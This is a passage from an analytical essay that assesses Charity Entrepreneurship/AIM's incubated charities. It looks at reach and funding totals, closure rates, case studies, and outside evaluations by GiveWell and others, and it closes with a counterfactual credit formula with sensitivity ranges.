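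A reader named Nick, who works in Uganda, objected to AIM's headline numbers of people "reached", writing that anyone with $10,000 could reach a million Ugandans with any message. AIM's own figures show that far more people can be reached than benefit. It said Family Empowerment Media's campaign in the Nigerian state of Kano reached 5.6 million people, and estimated that this led to 250,000 new contraceptive users and 200 fewer maternal deaths, or one death averted for every 28,000 people reached. The estimate assumes that the campaign caused the whole rise in contraceptive use while it was on the air. AIM's staff largely accepted the criticism. They said they had used reach because the charities were too young for their impact to be measured, and that measuring it would require randomized trials for many of them.

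The post also advertised the next program, ending with an invitation to apply. The reader who doubted the steady state saw this as a further reason for caution. That seems right, though AIM didn't always choose the most flattering examples. It left out Fortify Health, probably its best-funded charity at the time, explaining that space was limited and that some charities were wary of being associated with effective altruism.

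### Totals that are hard to add up

AIM has since published its results mainly as totals for all its charities together.

| Date | Charities launched | People | Animals | Money raised by the charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 23 | 15 million | up to 2.5 billion a year, potentially | $22.5 million |
| Around 2024 | over 40 | 35 million | 1 billion, potentially | over $30 million |
| March 2025 | about 46 | 47 million | – | – |
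| September 2026 | 50 | 75 million | 1 billion | $68 million |

Radio listeners made up most of the early totals. Nearly all of the 15 million people in AIM's 2023 total were Family Empowerment Media's audience. But AIM said in the same post that the charity had reached about 5 million listeners and had built the capacity to reach 10 million more. AIM's total therefore seems to include people the charity was only preparing to reach. Without them, it would have been about 6 million, counting each family that got vaccination reminders as one person. When the total was 35 million, Family Empowerment Media accounted for 20 million of it.

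The figure of 47 million comes from the trustees' description of the year's achievements in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Report & Audited Financial Statements 31 March 2025* (2025), not from the accounts covered by the auditor's opinion. It is cumulative, counting everyone the charities had reached since they launched. By September 2026, the front page of Charity Entrepreneurship's website described the charities as "now serving" 75 million people, which implies that they were helping all of them at once. AIM had already used the same figure in a recruitment post in March 2026. AIM doesn't break the number down by charity. If it includes the 50 million children whom the Lead Exposure Elimination Project hopes to protect through government action, two-thirds of the total depends on one charity's estimate.

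The animal totals are even less reliable. In 2023 the charities had potentially helped about 1.1 million fish and 1.4 million shrimp, roughly a thousandth of the 2.5 billion animals in the headline. They hoped to help the rest, mostly through non-binding agreements that Shrimp Welfare Project had signed. AIM later lowered the headline figure to 1 billion, although Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our charities* gives 2 billion alongside the same 35 million people. The September 2026 page describes the charities near the top as serving 1 billion animals, and further down as having the potential to improve 1 billion lives a year. Shrimp Welfare Project alone had reported agreements expected to cover 3.3 billion shrimp a year. These totals don't show whether the charities are helping more animals than in 2023.

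GiveWell's grants are better evidence, because someone outside AIM decided to spend money on the charities. By March 2025 GiveWell had funded nine of them, almost 20% of those AIM had launched, and had given $7.5 million to five of the nine in the previous year. That share is about half the 40% AIM claimed in 2023, but the two numbers measure different things. For example, GiveWell doesn't fund animal charities, and it sometimes pays for a pilot or a study without yet regarding the charity as one of the best.

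The $68 million the charities have raised is also a fairly concrete number, but a few of them received much of it. When the total was a little over $30 million, GiveWell had given Fortify Health about $10 million, and Suvita, which promotes vaccination in India, had received $3.3 million. The nearly 40 other charities had raised about $17 million, or less than $450,000 each on average. Funding is uneven from the seed grants onward. In Charity Entrepreneurship's *Introducing four brand-new charities!* (2024), AIM announced its largest grant so far, $264,000. The other three charities in that cohort got about $128,000 each.

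The money a charity raises also partly reflects AIM's reputation. Savoie said in 2025 that some funders were "categorically more excited" about AIM's charities than about identical ones from elsewhere, and he suspected that the program gave its charities almost too much of an advantage. A donor who treats past fundraising as evidence of a charity's quality may be relying partly on other donors' trust in AIM.

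AIM doesn't always keep its totals up to date. The September 2026 page gives more than $3.6 million in seed grants, less than the $3.9 million AIM reported when it had only a little over 40 charities. The page understates the total, because the seed grants up to March 2023 and those of the last three cohorts with published totals, including the $696,000 reported in *Announcing four new charities!* (Ambitious Impact, 2025), already add up to almost $3.9 million without counting any cohort in between.

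### How many charities survive

The website groups the charities' logos by launch year up to 2025 but doesn't mark which have closed. A count based on AIM's announcements and the charities' updates covers 43 of the 50 charities. In the table, a charity counts as active if it or AIM described its current work in 2025 or 2026.

| Launch year | Charities counted | Active | Closed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
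| 2016–2017 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2020 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2021 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2022 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2023 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 30 | 2 | 11 |

"Unclear" does not mean closed, since that column includes Fortify Health and Suvita. The table also omits two active charities that lack a clear launch year, Ansh and Giving Green (a guide for climate donors). Most of the definitely active charities are young, so the count is weak evidence of how long CE's charities last. Cohort membership can also be uncertain. The charities' updates place Learning Alliance, which trains teachers in Uganda, in the 2024 cohort, but the audited report does not include it among the nine charities launched that year.

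AIM's statements imply more closures than the two in the table. In July 2026, Kagel told Coefficient Giving that about 25% of the charities shut down within two years. About 37 of the 50 had launched at least two years earlier, so roughly nine should have closed. The interviewer referred to more than 50 nonprofits "that are still active", which can't be true if Kagel is right. In September 2024, Savoie had implied a rate of about 17%. The increase could mean that more charities are failing, that AIM is encouraging them to close sooner, or that one of the figures is imprecise. Neither figure separates mergers from closures, and the number of mergers remains unknown.

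A higher closure rate isn't necessarily bad. Savoie's 2024 figure came up in *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, a discussion started by an anonymous writer who worried that effective altruists had become too quick to quit. The writer argued that policy work can take years to show results and that a project with a 20% chance of success may still be worth continuing. Savoie thought that founders still tended to keep weak projects going too long, and that if a cohort had started six charities, closing the worst two after two years and moving their people and money to the best two would do far more good. That would be a closure rate of 33%, about double AIM's at the time.

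The case for closing a charity depends on where its people and money go next. Savoie guessed that around 75% of founders who close a charity go on to something most people would regard as very high impact, often at another CE charity. The anonymous writer pointed out that such jobs attract strong applicants anyway, so moving a founder into one may add less than moving the money. The argument about money assumes that donors would otherwise have funded something equally good. If a weak charity has won a grant from a foundation that would never fund effective altruists' other projects, closing it may free no money for those projects.

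AIM's view of failure seems to have changed since 2023. When a reader suggested that year that CE's high success rate should lead it to try riskier projects, Savoie thought weaker charities might take funders' money away from stronger ones. Kagel now thinks the closure rate could be higher, because a program that depends on a few big successes should expect many failures. Kagel considers the real failures to be charities that have a middling impact for too long. But such a charity counts as a survivor, and the 2023 scheme would put it in the "steady state" category, where outsiders can't distinguish it from a promising charity that needs another year.

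### Two charities that closed

AIM recommended postpartum family planning, meaning advice about contraception soon after a birth, as an idea for its 2022 program. The founders of Maternal Health Initiative took it up in Ghana. One of them, Ben Williamson, now directs AIM's recruitment. In April 2023 the founders trained about 25 nurses and midwives, found a month later that the counseling was inconsistent, and redesigned the training. They then tested two versions in six hospitals from September to December. In one, staff gave each woman about 20 minutes of counseling at a checkup after the birth. In the other, staff gave a group talk to mothers who had brought their babies for vaccination and spoke with them individually for a much shorter time.

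In a fundraising appeal before the final results came in, Maternal Health Initiative reported that individual counseling at postnatal checkups had risen 4.3-fold, and it planned to expand through 2024 if the results were strong. The founders' closing account, published in March 2024, gives a smaller increase, from 18% of women to 40%. They had hoped contraceptive use would rise by about 10 percentage points, but surveys right after the appointments showed no significant change in either version of the program. In phone surveys two weeks later, use among women from the postnatal checkups had gone from zero to 22%, but the researchers had reached only about 40 to 50 women in each round, and the founders didn't trust the result.

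They closed mainly because even the 10-point rise they had aimed for probably wouldn't have made the program worth expanding. They had found only three studies that measured whether programs like theirs affected pregnancies. Two showed no effect, and one showed a 0.7% fall in pregnancies that came too soon after a birth. The pilot suggested that most of the women were already unlikely to become pregnant. At the postnatal checkups, more than 95% said they were abstaining from sex, and almost all were breastfeeding, which also delays fertility. Survey data from 39 countries put the average period of natural protection after a birth at over 14 months, and contraception adds little during that time.

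The founders considered other work in Ghana, but the country is relatively healthy for the region, and stronger groups were already working on other kinds of family planning. One founder no longer wanted to work in the field. So they decided to pass their remaining money on to other organizations. Co-founder Sarah Eustis-Guthrie stressed in Devex's *The case against funding postpartum family planning* that they hadn't run out. They also listed their own mistakes, such as testing two versions at once and spending weeks on desk research into questions that a few thousand dollars of fieldwork could have settled. During one visit they saw that staff weren't using the counseling materials, although the surveys had indicated that they were.

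Kagel is fairly happy with this failure because it was the idea that failed, and the founders discovered it. They did handle it quickly and well. But AIM's researchers and the wider field had both judged these programs by how many women took up contraception, although the benefit depends on preventing pregnancies. One of the three discouraging studies dates from 2021, before AIM's 2022 program, though the result takes up only one line in it. An outside evaluator using the field's usual measure would probably have approved the idea too.

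The Center for Effective Aid Policy closed two months later, and its director found the reasons much harder to work out. It began in October 2022 with $160,000 and a plan to persuade governments to spend foreign aid more cost-effectively. Within weeks, the founders rushed out a campaign against a cut to Swedish aid, which failed. They then gained a surprising amount of access to policymakers. They presented to the British Treasury and met politicians in three countries' parliaments in a single month, and two Dutch parties promised a larger share of aid for the poorest countries. But the meetings didn't lead to motions or pilot projects, and promised next steps repeatedly fell through.

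The director gives several explanations. Governments have committed much of their aid budgets years ahead, and hundreds of organizations compete for what is left. Politicians on the right were often receptive, but aid mattered little to their parties. The founders had never worked in international development, and their briefs weren't detailed or persuasive enough. One founder left after having a child, and the other lost motivation, put off writing emails and came to dread reading the reports needed to write better briefs. The charity's political adviser in the Netherlands thought that more time and better work could have got cost-effectiveness into the new government's coalition agreement. The director declined to say whether the idea or the execution was at fault.

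AIM evidently still believes in the area, since in April 2026 it was looking for mid-career professionals to start a charity on foreign aid spending (Ambitious Impact, 2026, *Introducing the Specialist Founder Track of Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program*). Seven months earlier, Savoie had named overvaluing experience in a field as one of AIM's early mistakes. These positions could both be right if experience matters more for persuading officials than for delivering a tested treatment. In January 2026, twenty months after the closure, Charity Entrepreneurship's page on the closed charity still included a request for $50,000 for 2023 and an estimate that the work would be 30 to 90 times as good as cash.

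### Animal Ask after five years

Animal Ask, which CE launched in 2020, researches which demands animal groups should make of companies and governments. It is still operating but doesn't know whether it is achieving anything. Animal Ask (2025) reviewed its 57 major projects, which had a total budget of about $820,000, and found that two had demonstrably benefited animals. One helped get a factory farm cancelled, and the other helped get fish included in an Australian state's animal welfare law, though Animal Ask isn't sure how much it contributed to either. Two more projects led a group not to pursue a weak campaign. Seventeen had no discernible impact, often because the client didn't use the advice, and 14 depend on campaigns that haven't finished. Most of the rest were general research whose effects are hard to trace.

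Two successes out of 57 is roughly what AIM had predicted. Its 2019 report on the idea gave each project about a 5% chance of having an impact, which implies about three successes in 57. AIM thought the rare successes would do enough good to justify the projects that failed. Whether the work was worthwhile therefore depends mainly on how much good the two successes did, which Animal Ask hasn't yet calculated.

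Animal Ask tried other measures in the meantime. For six of the projects with ongoing campaigns, it compared the campaign budgets its advice may have influenced with what it had spent on this kind of work. The budgets were 6.9 to 11.5 times its spending, depending on how long the campaigns last, so Animal Ask would justify its costs if its advice made those campaigns 9% to 14% more effective. The comparison doesn't show whether the advice made them more effective. Two trainees in AIM's research program evaluated the charity over two weeks in 2023. They viewed it positively, but found the evidence inconclusive and had to rely on Animal Ask's own model.

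Animal Ask also cited the 40/40/20 claim, mistakenly applying it to 50 charities instead of 23, to argue that a CE charity picked at random has a 40% to 80% chance of success. The 80% figure counts every charity in the steady state as a success. That is too generous, because Animal Ask itself would still belong in that group after five years, with a few promising signs and no reliable estimate of its cost-effectiveness.

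Unlike AIM's ratings, the review sets a deadline. Animal Ask says it should change its model or close if more of its projects haven't produced clear benefits by about 2028 to 2030. It considered waiting 15 or 20 years but preferred the earlier date because an organization that achieves nothing can always say it needs more time. It also questions whether a team of human researchers still makes sense now that AI tools can write much of this kind of report. Animal Ask was still publishing research in August 2026. Most of the 14 campaigns will probably have to finish before anyone can say whether CE was right to start the organization.

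## What outside evaluators have found

Outside evaluators have assessed several of CE's charities in detail, but apparently nobody has done the same for CE. Giving What We Can wrote in 2025 or later that it knew of no impact-focused evaluator that had directly evaluated CE. The statement appears in *AIM*, its entry for a fund that helps pay for the program's seed grants. The 2026 assessments described below also cover only individual charities.

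When GiveWell looks at a CE charity, it only needs to decide whether that charity should get more money, so a favorable review doesn't evaluate CE itself. An evaluator of CE would also have to count the charities that closed, add the cost of the research and training, and ask what the founders would have done otherwise, none of which GiveWell does in these reviews.

The nearest thing to an evaluation of CE is a project by Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research nonprofit that runs field trials of anti-poverty programs. CE wanted to know how cost-effective its incubation program was overall, which is hard to work out because its charities do such different work, from stunning shrimp to texting parents. IPA's *Optimizing Cost-Effectiveness for Impact-Driven Charities* describes a standard but flexible method for estimating their cost-effectiveness, which IPA developed using three of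 the charities. The method includes options for comparing charities across sectors and tools for sensitivity analysis, which show how much an estimate changes when one assumption changes. IPA also worked out what the method would cost to use in future and held a workshop for CE's leaders, partly on what to do when there is little evidence.

IPA's work, which CE paid for, gave CE a measurement method, but IPA published no estimate for the program or for any of the three charities. If CE applied the method to every charity it has launched, including those that closed, and published the results, outsiders could check its claim that 40% are among the best in their field.

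### Iron in wheat flour

Fortify Health has the longest history with an outside evaluator. It supplies Indian flour mills with the equipment and nutrients to fortify wheat flour with iron, folic acid and vitamin B12. GiveWell's *Fortify Health — General Support*, which explains its first grant in 2018, gives a 35% chance of another grant by May 2019. GiveWell made a second grant in August 2019 and a third, of $8.2 million over five years, in December 2021.

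GiveWell's *Fortify Health* explains the third grant. GiveWell expected the charity to be about 5 times as cost-effective as cash transfers (5x) over the next three years, and about 8x if it met its targets for new mills. At the time, GiveWell usually wanted at least 8x but would consider 5x to 8x. It therefore made the grant largely for the chance that Fortify Health would become more cost-effective, and it estimated a 60% chance that it would give the charity more money afterwards. AIM's website credited GiveWell with an estimate of 11x, apparently from an earlier analysis. In GiveWell's model, about half the benefit came from relieving anemia, 44% from better cognition in adults and 6% from better cognition in children. GiveWell had updated the model only superficially and still had several doubts about the evidence.

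According to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 30*, Fortify Health grew from seven mills to 125 on the open market in three years, above the 83 it had planned. The mills' output of fortified flour rose more than 30-fold, at about half the expected cost per person. In May 2026 GiveWell estimated that the grant had been about twice as cost-effective as it had projected, and it had recently given the charity another $10 million for two years. GiveWell had predicted in 2021 that success would be easy to judge because it could count the mills, but few AI safety groups produce anything that easy to count.

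Senanayake (2026), writing for Fortify Health in *From ~5x Cash to ~16x Cash*, reports that GiveWell's revised cost-effectiveness estimate for the charity is 12x cash and that a newer, provisional one is about 16.5x. Part of the increase reflects the charity's actual performance. It spent 69% of its budget and reached 28% more people than planned, so each person cost about 54% of the planned amount. That alone would raise the earlier estimate from 5x to about 9x. GiveWell also added two benefits to its model, fewer newborn deaths and a greater capacity for physical work.

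A third change is harder to interpret. The research firm IDinsight found that customers ate about 132 grams of wheat flour a day, where GiveWell had assumed 191. Each ton of flour therefore counts as reaching 45% more people, each of whom gets 31% less iron. If the 28% includes this change, then under the old assumption Fortify Health would have reached about 12% fewer people than planned, at a cost per person about 22% below plan instead of 46%. Either way, the charity did better than GiveWell expected, but probably by less than the jump from 5x to 12x suggests.

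Fortify Health's work with governments, which GiveWell had funded, also failed. The 2021 grant set aside $1.9 million to supply flour for schools in Maharashtra and to look for a way into larger government food programs. Senanayake reports that the responsible official turned down the Maharashtra project in July 2024, and that years of work with governments yielded only a single one-year pilot. GiveWell hadn't included this work in its cost-effectiveness estimate, so the failure didn't lower the estimate. Fortify Health has since switched to smaller programs with local bodies, and one in Gujarat now supplies school meals for about 555,000 pupils a day.

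GiveWell now has good evidence that Fortify Health can add iron to flour cheaply. It has weaker evidence of how much this improves people's lives, and is funding a randomized trial in Bangladesh to find out at what point people with low iron begin to notice symptoms. GiveWell has also tried to find faults in its own work on iron. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Iron Grantmaking* reports that GiveWell still rates iron among its most promising options in nutrition but expects to change some grant decisions.

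The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on life satisfaction, estimated that Fortify Health would produce 22 WELLBYs per $1,000. By Kaya Guides' conversion, that is only about 2.5 times as good as giving cash. Since GiveWell (2024) raised its estimate of GiveDirectly's cash program, 12x on GiveWell's scale has meant only three to four times as good as that program, so the two estimates are closer than they look. The Happier Lives Institute is a CE charity, so its estimate isn't fully independent of CE.

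### Vaccination reminders

Suvita came out of CE's 2019 program and merged the next year with Charity Science Health. It texts parents in India to remind them about vaccinations and recruits volunteer "immunization ambassadors" to promote vaccination locally. In April 2023, GiveWell gave it $3.3 million for three years. GiveWell estimated that the grant was 23 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, compared with its funding bar of 10 times at the time (*Suvita — SMS Reminders and Ambassadors for Immunization (April 2023)*, 2024).

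GiveWell's calculation for the largest part of the grant, $2 million for text messages in the state of Maharashtra, starts from a very small effect:

1. The money pays for reminders to the parents of about five million infants, at roughly 40 cents each.
2. The reminders raise the vaccination rate by about two percentage points.
3. An unvaccinated child in Maharashtra has a 0.4% risk of dying before the age of five, and vaccination removes about 90% of the risk from the diseases it targets.
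4. The program therefore prevents about 460 deaths of young children, at around $4,400 each, which is worth 8x cash.
5. Deaths prevented at later ages, higher incomes in adulthood and various adjustments bring the total to 26x.

Most of the 26x comes from the last step. GiveWell admits that it hadn't looked closely at one assumption in that step, that vaccines keep protecting children after they turn five. The second step matters even more, because the result is 13x if the reminders raise vaccination by one percentage point and 52x if they raise it by four. Even 13x was above GiveWell's bar, so it could be fairly confident in its decision despite being unsure of the exact figure.

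The evidence for the ambassadors was thinner. GiveWell assumed that they raise vaccination rates by seven percentage points. Suvita had roughly estimated that figure from a randomized trial in Haryana, and GiveWell hadn't yet examined it in depth. Founders Pledge relied on the same trial and noted that researchers had studied ambassadors less extensively than text messages. When GiveWell made the grant, it forecast a 75% chance that it would still consider the grant better than 10x after more research. It later marked that forecast as correct.

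GiveWell has since supported a second CE charity with the same approach. GiveWell's *Notify Health — Bridge Funding for Phone-Based Vaccination Reminder Program in Nigeria* describes a $160,000 grant in March 2025, enough to keep Notify Health running for six months while it tested cheaper ways to enroll parents.

### Radio and contraception

AIM has published conflicting accounts of who produced which cost-effectiveness estimate for Family Empowerment Media (FEM). Gosnell and Basnak clear this up in *Family Empowerment Media*, a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities. FEM's own estimate was 26.9x cash and Founders Pledge's was 22.2x, so AIM's first account reversed them. Gosnell and Basnak spent two weeks on the charity in February 2023 for an anonymous donor. They disclose that Basnak used to work at CE.

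FEM had borrowed its cost-effectiveness model from GiveWell. In 2022 GiveWell analyzed a similar radio campaign in Burkina Faso, estimated that such campaigns would be 1.1 to 5.4 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and decided not to investigate further. FEM then put its own figures from Kano into the same model. The result was much higher, mainly because FEM had spent 18 cents per woman reached, while GiveWell expected a large campaign like the one in Burkina Faso to cost 90 cents or more. GiveWell reopened its investigation after FEM asked it to reconsider.

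The result also depends on how long the effect lasts. GiveWell had assumed 1.5 extra years of contraception for each woman the campaign persuaded, apparently without supporting data, and halving that number would halve the estimate. Gosnell and Basnak thought the effect probably lasted longer. They suspected that both existing estimates were too low, but were too uncertain to put limits on the true figure. AIM quotes them as finding up to 60x, a number that doesn't appear in their summary.

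Later evidence from Kano points the other way. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Major Nigerian radio campaign failed to sustain rise in contraception uptake* (2026) summarizes a study led by Arnold Okpani, one of its graduates, that used five years of clinic records to compare Kano with the neighboring state of Jigawa, which didn't receive the broadcasts. The number of women starting contraception rose at first in Kano. It then fell relative to Jigawa by a further 0.29 per 1,000 women each month, and visits for family planning advice fell at almost the same rate.

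This study is better evidence than the before-and-after survey behind the claim of 250,000 new users, because it has a comparison group and covers a much longer period. It isn't conclusive, because it counted women who *started* using contraception. If a campaign persuades many women early, fewer are left to start later, even if the total number of users stays high. A comparison of just two states can also mislead if something else changed in one of them. Still, the findings make the more optimistic assumptions about persistence hard to defend.

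A randomized trial should give a clearer answer, if FEM can complete it. GiveWell's *Family Empowerment Media — Radio Transmitters for an RCT (March 2023)* describes a plan to randomly assign about 165 areas around health clinics to two groups. One group would hear FEM's programs for 23 months, while in the other small transmitters would replace the programs with music. The researchers would then measure contraceptive use and pregnancies, and measure them again a year later. The Burkina Faso trial had only 16 radio stations to randomize, so this one could measure the effect more precisely. GiveWell paid $500,000 towards the transmitters.

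Family Empowerment Media (FEM) planned to begin the trial in November 2023, but it hadn't raised enough money by then and postponed the start to mid-2024. After the US cut foreign aid, FEM had to reconsider which states to use, and hhart, writing for the charity, reported that it had redesigned the trial to start in two waves. In July 2026 FEM was on air in Kaduna, one of the states in the original plan, and was still raising money to strengthen its evidence. It reported no trial results. If the trial includes the current two-year campaign in Kaduna, the first results will probably come in 2027 at the earliest, about seven years after FEM began.

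### Stunning shrimp

Animal Charity Evaluators renewed its recommendation of Shrimp Welfare Project on November 4, 2025, according to its *Announcing our 2025 Charity Recommendations* (2025). The evaluator's staff examined the reasoning and evidence for each step by which the charity is supposed to help shrimp, checked a sample of its claims, and estimated the cost-effectiveness of its two main programs, which account for 87% of its spending.

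Shrimp Welfare Project's larger program gives producers electrical stunners, so that shrimp lose consciousness before slaughter instead of suffocating or dying in icy water. Its smaller program removes sludge from the bottom of ponds in India if the farmers agree to keep fewer shrimp. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project* estimates that a dollar averts 48 suffering-adjusted days through stunning and 729 through sludge removal, so on these numbers the charity should put its money into sludge removal.

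The evaluators' confidence in the two programs was in the opposite order. They were "strongly convinced" that providing stunners helps shrimp but only "moderately convinced" about removing sludge, because the studies of its effect are few and poor. The improvements the charity measured might also have come from keeping fewer shrimp in each pond. The evaluators therefore gave both estimates only moderate weight. That seems right, and it is a reason to be wary of ranking incubated charities by a single number.

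Shrimp Welfare Project estimated early on that it could help 625 shrimp per dollar. The evaluators' current estimates are higher in this case, at about 10,000 per dollar for stunning and over 1,000 for sludge removal. These figures only count animals, so a shrimp that dies less painfully counts the same as one that lives for months in cleaner water.

The larger figure also depends on producers using the stunners properly. By the time of the review, the charity had deployed eight of the 17 stunners it had agreed to provide. The evaluators saw a small risk that badly used stunners would make slaughter more painful, and the charity plans to have third parties check them. Its work with supermarkets looks more solid. Seven of the 11 main shrimp retailers in the UK have made public commitments. Only one producer has signed up without pressure from a retailer. All of this assumes that shrimp can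 suffer, which the evaluators consider a strong possibility but not a certainty.

### What the endorsements are worth

Evaluators spend most of their time on charities that already look good. For its 2025 round, Animal Charity Evaluators invited applications and picked ten charities, partly for the quality of those applications. Six of the ten already held its recommendation, according to its *Announcing the Animal Charities Under Evaluation in 2025* (2025). A charity that has achieved little rarely gets a detailed public assessment unless its founders write one, as the founders of Maternal Health Initiative did. Good assessments of four charities are therefore very weak evidence about the average of 50 charities.

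The evaluators also tend to use the same research that led AIM to the idea. When AIM recommended family planning radio campaigns in 2020, it took the effect size from a single randomized trial in Burkina Faso. Founders Pledge's *Family Empowerment Media* cites the same trial as the main reason to expect FEM to work, and GiveWell also used the trial's result. The trial found that contraceptive use rose by 5.9 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. All three organizations reached favorable estimates, and all three estimates are wrong if that result was a fluke or doesn't apply to Nigeria.

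Some of the data comes from the charities themselves. Suvita supplied the estimate for its ambassadors, and Fortify Health's staff collected the flour iron measurements that GiveWell saw in 2021. This is hard to avoid with young charities because nobody else has studied them.

Some evaluators also have financial ties to the charities they assess, and an evaluator that has already backed a charity has some reason to hope it does well. Open Philanthropy, one of AIM's main funders, paid for GiveWell's 2021 grant to Fortify Health. Founders Pledge, another main funder of AIM, gave FEM $70,000, partly to better position it to seek money for a trial (Founders Pledge's *Family Empowerment Media (FEM)* explains the grant). Animal Charity Evaluators gave Shrimp Welfare Project a grant in 2022, before first recommending it.

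Two endorsements can also rest on one judgment. Giving What We Can used to recommend Suvita because Founders Pledge had rated it highly. Suvita dropped off the list when Giving What We Can limited it to charities recommended by evaluators whose methods it had examined, as its *Childhood Immunisation Campaigns* explains. Suvita's work hadn't become worse, and the original recommendation had added no evidence beyond Founders Pledge's rating.

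Even so, a grant from GiveWell means more than a favorable review, because GiveWell could have spent the money on something else. Fortify Health and Suvita had to compete with malaria nets, vitamin supplements and cash incentives for vaccination, which have much longer records. The latest grant to Fortify Health is the most convincing, because GiveWell made it after comparing several years of results with its own written forecast. GiveWell could have ended its support instead, since the 2021 grant included money to wind it down.

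Smaller grants are weaker evidence that a charity is effective. GiveWell bought FEM's transmitters to find out whether the program works, and left other funders to pay for the broadcasts. It thought there was a 40% chance that FEM could have raised the full $2.8 million for the trial without its help, in which case the grant would mostly have saved another donor $500,000. The money for Notify Health was meant to keep a promising idea going for a few months. But at least two CE charities beat strong competition to win millions of dollars for expansion, which few charities of their age and size manage.

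Fortify Health is the better documented of the two, but it reflects CE's current method less because it began before CE had a cohort or a training course.

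## How much of the result the incubator can claim

Researchers have used comparison groups to measure the effect of some business incubators. Apparently no such study exists for CE, so any estimate of its share of the credit for a successful charity has to rest on assumptions about the founders, the idea and the money.

The founders might have started a charity anyway. Most of the company founders in Founding to Give thought they would probably have started something without AIM. The chance is probably lower for charity founders, most of whom arrive without an idea. But AIM looks for people who have already run their own projects, and such people are more likely than most to found something.

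AIM publishes its research, so someone else might also have taken up the idea. This doesn't seem to happen quickly, since two of AIM's three animal ideas from 2024 went a year without founders even though AIM was recruiting for them. If another team would have acted on the idea, the program mostly replaced one set of founders with another and can claim only the difference between their results.

The founders also gave up other work, and the donors gave up other uses of their money. Samantha Kagel told Coefficient Giving that AIM's allowance for both is "pretty conservative", but gave no figures. Charity Entrepreneurship conceded in *Why founding charities is one of the highest impact things one can* (2018) that a charity that hires and raises money only among effective altruists has to be compared with wherever those people would otherwise have worked or donated. It argued that charities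 could largely avoid the problem by finding staff and donors outside that group.

Charity Entrepreneurship's charities have drawn only part of their funding from outside the effective altruism movement. Their main funders include GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, along with outside foundations such as Mulago. GiveWell's grant to Suvita, at 23 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers, gives a rough idea of how much to deduct for the good the money would have done elsewhere. If GiveWell would otherwise have spent it on something close to its bar of 10 times, the money would have done about 43% as much good without Suvita.

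Such deductions can remove most of an organization's apparent impact. In its impact evaluation for 2023–2024, Giving What We Can estimated that the average person who takes its 10% pledge donates about $100,000. It credited itself with only about $15,000 of that after discounting for delay, donations to less effective charities, and giving that would have happened anyway.

### What AIM spends on each charity

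AIM spent £3.95 million in the year to March 2025 and launched nine charities through CE, or £439,000 per charity. That figure overstates AIM's own spending because £1.97 million of the total was grants that AIM passed on, according to the notes to Charity Entrepreneurship's accounts. Some of these grants went to older charities such as Kaya Guides. None of the named recipients belongs to the February 2025 cohort, whose program ended after the accounts closed, so the grants and the nine launches don't cover the same set of charities.

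Excluding the grants, AIM spent £1.98 million, or £220,000 per charity. This money also paid for four other programs. One of them, Founding to Give, cost about £260,000 per cohort, and leaving it out lowers the figure to £191,000. Another launched the five fundraising organizations, and including those in the number of launches lowers the figure further, to £123,000. So AIM probably spends between £120,000 and £220,000 to launch a charity, or roughly $155,000 to $280,000. The donors' seed grants, which averaged about $144,000 for the nine charities, are additional.

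The accounts probably understate what the staff's time is worth. AIM generally pays £40,000 to £50,000 for full-time work, and many of its staff could presumably earn more or do similarly useful work elsewhere.

### A formula for net credit

The incubator's net credit for a charity can be written as:

**Net credit = (V × p) + E − D**

- V is the value of everything the charity achieves.
- p is the chance that nothing equivalent would have existed without the program.
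- E is the value of an earlier start, in case the charity would have existed but later.
- D is the value of the work and donations that the charity displaced.

D counts only to the extent that the program changed what happened. If the founders would have started the same charity on the same day without the program, they would also have left the same jobs and used the same donations.

In this invented example, $1 of value is the good that a dollar does at GiveWell's top charities. CE's charities had raised $68 million by September 2026. Judging by the known launch years, they had existed for a little over three and a half years on average, so a typical charity raised roughly $375,000 a year. Suppose a charity spends this much each year for four years, or $1.5 million in total, and is 1.5 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. V is then $2.25 million.

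Suppose also a 60% chance that nothing equivalent would have existed and a 40% chance that the same charity would have started a year later. The first term is $1.35 million. A year of the charity's work is worth $562,500, so the earlier start adds 40% of that, or $225,000.

The displaced resources are the donors' money and the founders' time. If the money would otherwise have done two-thirds as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities, it would have done $1 million of good. If each of the two founders would have done $75,000 of good a year in another job, their time adds $600,000 over four years. The program is responsible for displacing all of this in the 60% case and a quarter of it in the 40% case, so on these assumptions D is 70% of $1.6 million, or $1.12 million.

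The net credit is therefore $455,000, about a fifth of what the charity achieved. If AIM spent $250,000 on the launch and could have given that money to GiveWell's top charities instead, the program produced about $205,000 more value than the donation would have.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Starting value | Values tried | Net credit |
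|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's cost-effectiveness, relative to GiveWell's top charities | 1.5 times | 1 to 2 times | −$70,000 to $980,000 |
| Good each founder would otherwise do | $75,000 a year | $150,000 to $0 | $35,000 to $875,000 |
| Good the donors' money would otherwise do, per dollar | $0.67 | $1 to $0.33 | $105,000 to $805,000 |
| Chance that nothing equivalent would have existed | 60% | 30% to 90% | $309,000 to $601,000 |
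| Delay if the charity would have existed anyway | 1 year | 0 to 2 years | $390,000 to $520,000 |

The charity's cost-effectiveness affects the result most. The ranges are guesses, and different ones could reorder the next few rows. But whatever the ranges, the chance that the founders would have gone ahead anyway changes only the size of the program's credit and can't turn a harmful launch into a good one. For example, a charity exactly as good as GiveWell's top charities comes out slightly negative here, because it took two people away from useful jobs. If its founders needed the incubator, the incubator is responsible for more of that loss.

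So an incubator that can investigate only one thing should probably compare its charities with what the same people and money would have done otherwise, and worry less about whether the founders needed its help. In AI safety, the value of the founders' other work could be a particularly large amount to subtract from the incubator's result. If Marius Hobbhahn is right about the surplus of capable candidates, some founders would be giving up little. But the people best able to lead a research group are also the most likely to have a good job already.

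### Why three parties can each claim everything

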